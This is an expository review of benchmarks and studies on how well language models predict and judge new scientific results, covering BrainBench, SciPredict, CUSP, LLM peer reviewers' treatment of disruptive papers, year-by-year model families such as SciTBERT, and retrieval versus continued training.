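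A model can also stay confident in a result that later work has overturned. In March 2014 the BICEP2 team announced that its telescope at the South Pole had found traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. In early 2015 a joint analysis with the Planck satellite's team found no significant evidence of these waves once it allowed for dust in our galaxy. A model with a cutoff in the spring of 2014 would have learned from many papers about the discovery and none withdrawing it. Still, because failed replications take time to appear, a calibrated model should be less sure of a striking result from the months just before its cutoff than of one that has survived five years of checking. No one seems to have measured how often current models defend overturned results.

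The third problem arises when somebody gives the model a new paper that contradicts what it learned in training. Suppose the model penalizes the paper's claim by four bits, and papers of this kind are wrong 5% of the time whichever theory is true. The paper then supplies at most log2(0.95/0.05), or 4.2 bits, of evidence, which brings the claim to just over even odds. A model that still gives the claim close to even odds after one surprising paper may therefore be updating correctly.

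Language models can revise their beliefs too little or too easily. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research in which models revised their beliefs too little when given contradictory evidence. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), Yanjie He asked four models about 40 published findings on the effects of policies. On questions with three options (increase, decrease or no significant change), the models were right 72% of the time when the prompt simply asked the question. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, they were right 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

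*EconCausal* (2025) tests a subtler conflict by showing a model a related study from one setting, sometimes with the result deliberately misreported, and asking what happens in another. Two economic studies can report opposite effects and both be right, so a model shouldn't simply copy the result in the prompt.

### BrainBench

The best-known early test of predicting new results is BrainBench. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the result in each, for example from "decreases" to "increases", but not the background or methods. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the original. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, which is the same method as comparing the surprisal of two matched sentences about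 drift.

The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. The neuroscientists' accuracy was only 66.2% even on the answers where they rated their own expertise highest. If both versions start out equally probable, a model's choice supplies 2.1 bits of evidence about the result, and a neuroscientist's supplies 0.8. When a model chooses the wrong result, it therefore puts the true one about 2.1 bits behind, and one fossil find in the drift example would more than make up that difference.

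The models don't seem to have memorized the answers. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were using information from the whole abstract. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A model can evidently do well by learning statistical patterns, without reading an experiment anything like a neuroscientist does.

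BrainBench also consists almost entirely of ordinary advances. If one paper in 1,000 started a scientific revolution, a set of 200 would have an 18% chance of including at least one. A model that got every revolutionary result wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on average. The two versions of each abstract use the same concepts and methods. A geological BrainBench from 1925 might have included questions about whether a rock layer in Brazil was thicker or thinner than the one below it, and a model could have answered nearly all such questions correctly while giving continental drift a very low probability.

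### Harder tests from 2026

Models have done less well on tests that require predictions in words. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, while others require a number or a written prediction, so guessing would usually fail. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%.

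The experts were much better than the models at judging when their answers were likely to be right. They got about 5% right on the experiments they considered least predictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models got around 20% right however predictable they rated the outcome. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the difference in perplexity was large. The two tests differ in both their questions and how they measure confidence. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues note that calculating perplexity required access to the models' parameters, and that asking a model in words may be less reliable. Their chat-tuned models also did worse than the untuned versions. Both are further reasons to calculate a text-trained prior from an untuned model's probabilities.

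Wu and colleagues' benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, widely read AI papers and AI leaderboards. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, the best of six models scored 52.6%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. But GPT-5.4 scored 49% on advances after its training cutoff and only 50% on earlier ones, which it could have read about. Its low score on the later advances is therefore weak evidence of how it treats new science.

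GPT-5.4 did much better at choosing which of four approaches would produce an advance than at proposing one itself. It chose correctly 79% of the time, while its own proposals scored 5.0 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for how closely they matched what the researchers did. A proposal can still be good science if the researchers succeeded by another route.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors between four months and more than two years. Wu and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias. Some of it probably arises because the list included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly thinks that each of ten advances is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years will seem far too pessimistic to someone who checks only the one that arrived in the first year.

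On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, people scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 52.5%, although both had the same background documents. But the people answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognized, but they still knew roughly how AI had developed since GPT-4o's cutoff in October 2023.

Training and retrieval can produce better forecasts in a narrow field. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two AI research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. It combines a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a program that retrieves papers. The system was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing ideas published after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and clearly beat human experts.

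### Does accuracy fall at the cutoff?

If a model relies on having read the answer, its accuracy should drop for papers published after its training cutoff. *CGBench* (2025) tests this with evidence from clinical genetics. *PreScience* (2026) tests it by asking models to predict what a new paper will contribute, and grades the predictions with its own score.

| Test | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
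|---|---|---|---|
| *CGBench*, precision | GPT-4o | 39.3% | 26.7% |
| *CGBench*, precision | Llama 4 | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, choice of approach | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, choice of approach | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| *PreScience*, score | GPT-5.2 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| *PreScience*, score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 5.06 |

Most of the changes are small, and the larger drops in *CGBench* have wide error margins. Results from other tests also conflict. *InquiTree* (2026) found that every model it tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which includes a task on predicting awards, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 17.7 percentage points while several other models rose by at least ten. The later questions may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. Even a clear drop wouldn't show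 that a model rated the new results as unlikely, since the drop could equally come from having no memorized answers to draw on.

A better test would compare new findings that agree with the earlier literature with those that contradict it. No published test seems to have done this for results that appeared after a model's training cutoff. The closest evidence comes from Yanjie He's policy questions, which include findings that most people would not expect. For example, one well-known study found that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made them late more often.

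On the three-option questions, the models got 69% of these counter-intuitive findings right and 68% of the obvious ones, so surprise made no overall difference. Asking the models to think step by step helped more on the obvious findings, where it raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, than on the counter-intuitive ones, where it raised accuracy by 13.8. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive questions right, while GPT-4.1 got only 43.2%.

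These results are only a rough guide to new science. The studies date from 1990 to 2020, and Yanjie He chose ones prominent enough to be in the models' training data. A finding that surprises most people may also be familiar to economists. A model could have learned about the daycare fines as a standard example from an economics textbook, whereas a model trained on the literature of 1925 would have had no textbook explaining why continents move.

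### How model reviewers treat unconventional papers

Researchers have also begun to use language models to review papers. If these models favour conventional work, they could affect what gets published and therefore what later models learn.

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models review papers that already had human reviews. The models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, while the human medians were mostly between 3 and 7. The study also compared scores with a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the older work it built on. Disruption had a correlation of −0.09 with human scores and −0.21 with scores from the model gpt-oss-120b. Both the humans and the model tended to give disruptive papers somewhat lower scores, and the tendency was stronger in the model. But even the model's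 correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in its scores.

The results for unusual combinations of earlier work are harder to interpret. Most models' scores correlated weakly and positively with both novelty and conventionality, while human scores correlated negatively with both. Akella and colleagues suggest that models may favour work that combines familiar elements. In the original version of both measures, a high number means a common combination. If the study kept that scale, most models slightly preferred common combinations and the human reviewers preferred unusual ones.

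These papers were probably published before the models' training cutoffs, because the analysis needed five years of citations for each one. A model's training data could have shown which papers had become famous, and the model could still have given disruptive ones lower scores. It might score disruptive papers published after its cutoff even lower, or it might score all papers more alike because it has less information about their fame to rely on.

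*LLM-REVal* (2025) looked at a few human-written papers that model reviewers had scored low through several simulated rounds of revision. Human reviewers at a machine-learning conference had given these papers middling scores of about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. This shows that models can undervalue work that experts consider publishable, but it doesn't show that they did so because the work was unconventional. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) treats difficulty in recognizing exploratory work as a problem for both human and automated review. It also points out that a reviewer who can't tell good papers from bad ones rewards work that takes little effort to produce, whoever wrote it.

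Consulting several models may not help much, because agreement between models that share their sources adds little evidence. Zhang and Evans found that the models they compared ranked papers by surprisal in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93. On BrainBench, the same questions tended to be difficult for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models and 0.15 between models and people. A human reviewer is more likely to catch something the models missed.

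### Models with a new cutoff every year

Testing a single model can show how it responds to findings from after its cutoff, but not how its responses would have changed as the literature grew. Researchers can study that change with a series of models that have successive cutoffs. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained 13 models on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2025. They trained each one from scratch with its own tokenizer.

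*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two earlier families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. The first ChronoBERT model was trained only on text from before 2000, and each later one continued training from its predecessor. This saves computation, but the models all share a modern tokenizer, which Gebhart and Funk note could leak information about later vocabulary. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions of ChronoGPT that follow instructions, including one limited to text up to 1999.

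Researchers can use these families to measure how much later knowledge improves an apparent forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this for share trading based on news headlines. Returns were 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when each year's headlines went to a model with a cutoff in the previous year, and 33.0 when the latest model judged all the headlines. Hindsight therefore increased the apparent return by about a sixth.

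The same comparison could work for scientific claims. The SciTBERT models learned by predicting hidden words, so an experimenter could hide the last word of a sentence about the cause of BICEP2's signal and compare the probabilities of "waves" and "dust" in the models for 2013, 2014 and 2015. If the odds moved towards "waves" and then back towards "dust", the shift would show how quickly a prior learned from text follows a discovery and its withdrawal. These odds can be compared across years even though the models' vectors, the lists of numbers they use to represent documents, can't.

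Gebhart and Funk haven't tested their models on judging new findings. Their 2020 model did unusually badly on most tasks. For example, it scored 24.8 on predicting quantities such as citation counts, compared with 29.6 for the 2019 model and 29.4 for the 2021 one. Retraining it from a different random start made little difference. If the models were used to judge theories, a sudden change in a theory's probability between 2019 and 2020 could therefore reflect a weak model rather than a change in the literature.

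### Retrieval and continued training

The simplest way to supply a finding that a model lacks is to search for it and put it in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 advances, first limiting the search to text from before the cutoff and then removing the limit. For advances after GPT-5.4's cutoff, the limited search raised its score for predicting dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the limit raised it by another 0.44. But a model can look up a paper's publication date and still rate its conclusion as unlikely, so these results don't show that retrieval would raise that rating.

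The source of the background material also affects accuracy. In *SciPredict*, facts that experts selected from earlier studies raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Background that the models wrote themselves often lowered it, and adding the experts' facts usually didn't make up for the loss. A model asked about continental drift in 1925 might have written background about land bridges, the rival explanation.

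Continued training uses new text to update a model's parameters instead of putting that text in the prompt. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience from 2002 to 2022. Its BrainBench accuracy rose by 3%, or five or six more correct answers out of 200. All this text was older than the findings in the test, so the training improved predictions from the existing literature. The experiment didn't test whether the model would accept a finding that contradicted that literature.

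Continued training on everything a field publishes would also reproduce the field's delays in accepting new ideas. The training data for a model in 1968 would have included only a few papers on magnetic stripes among decades of writing on continental drift. Retrieval could supply the model with a stripe paper directly, if the search ranked it above the hundreds of older papers on the same question.

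Both remedies also depend on someone having done the research. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues warn that scientists may drop a study when a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. Sometimes dropping it would save money. But if the model is wrong because of an error or a gap in the literature, the abandoned study could have been the breakthrough that corrected the literature.
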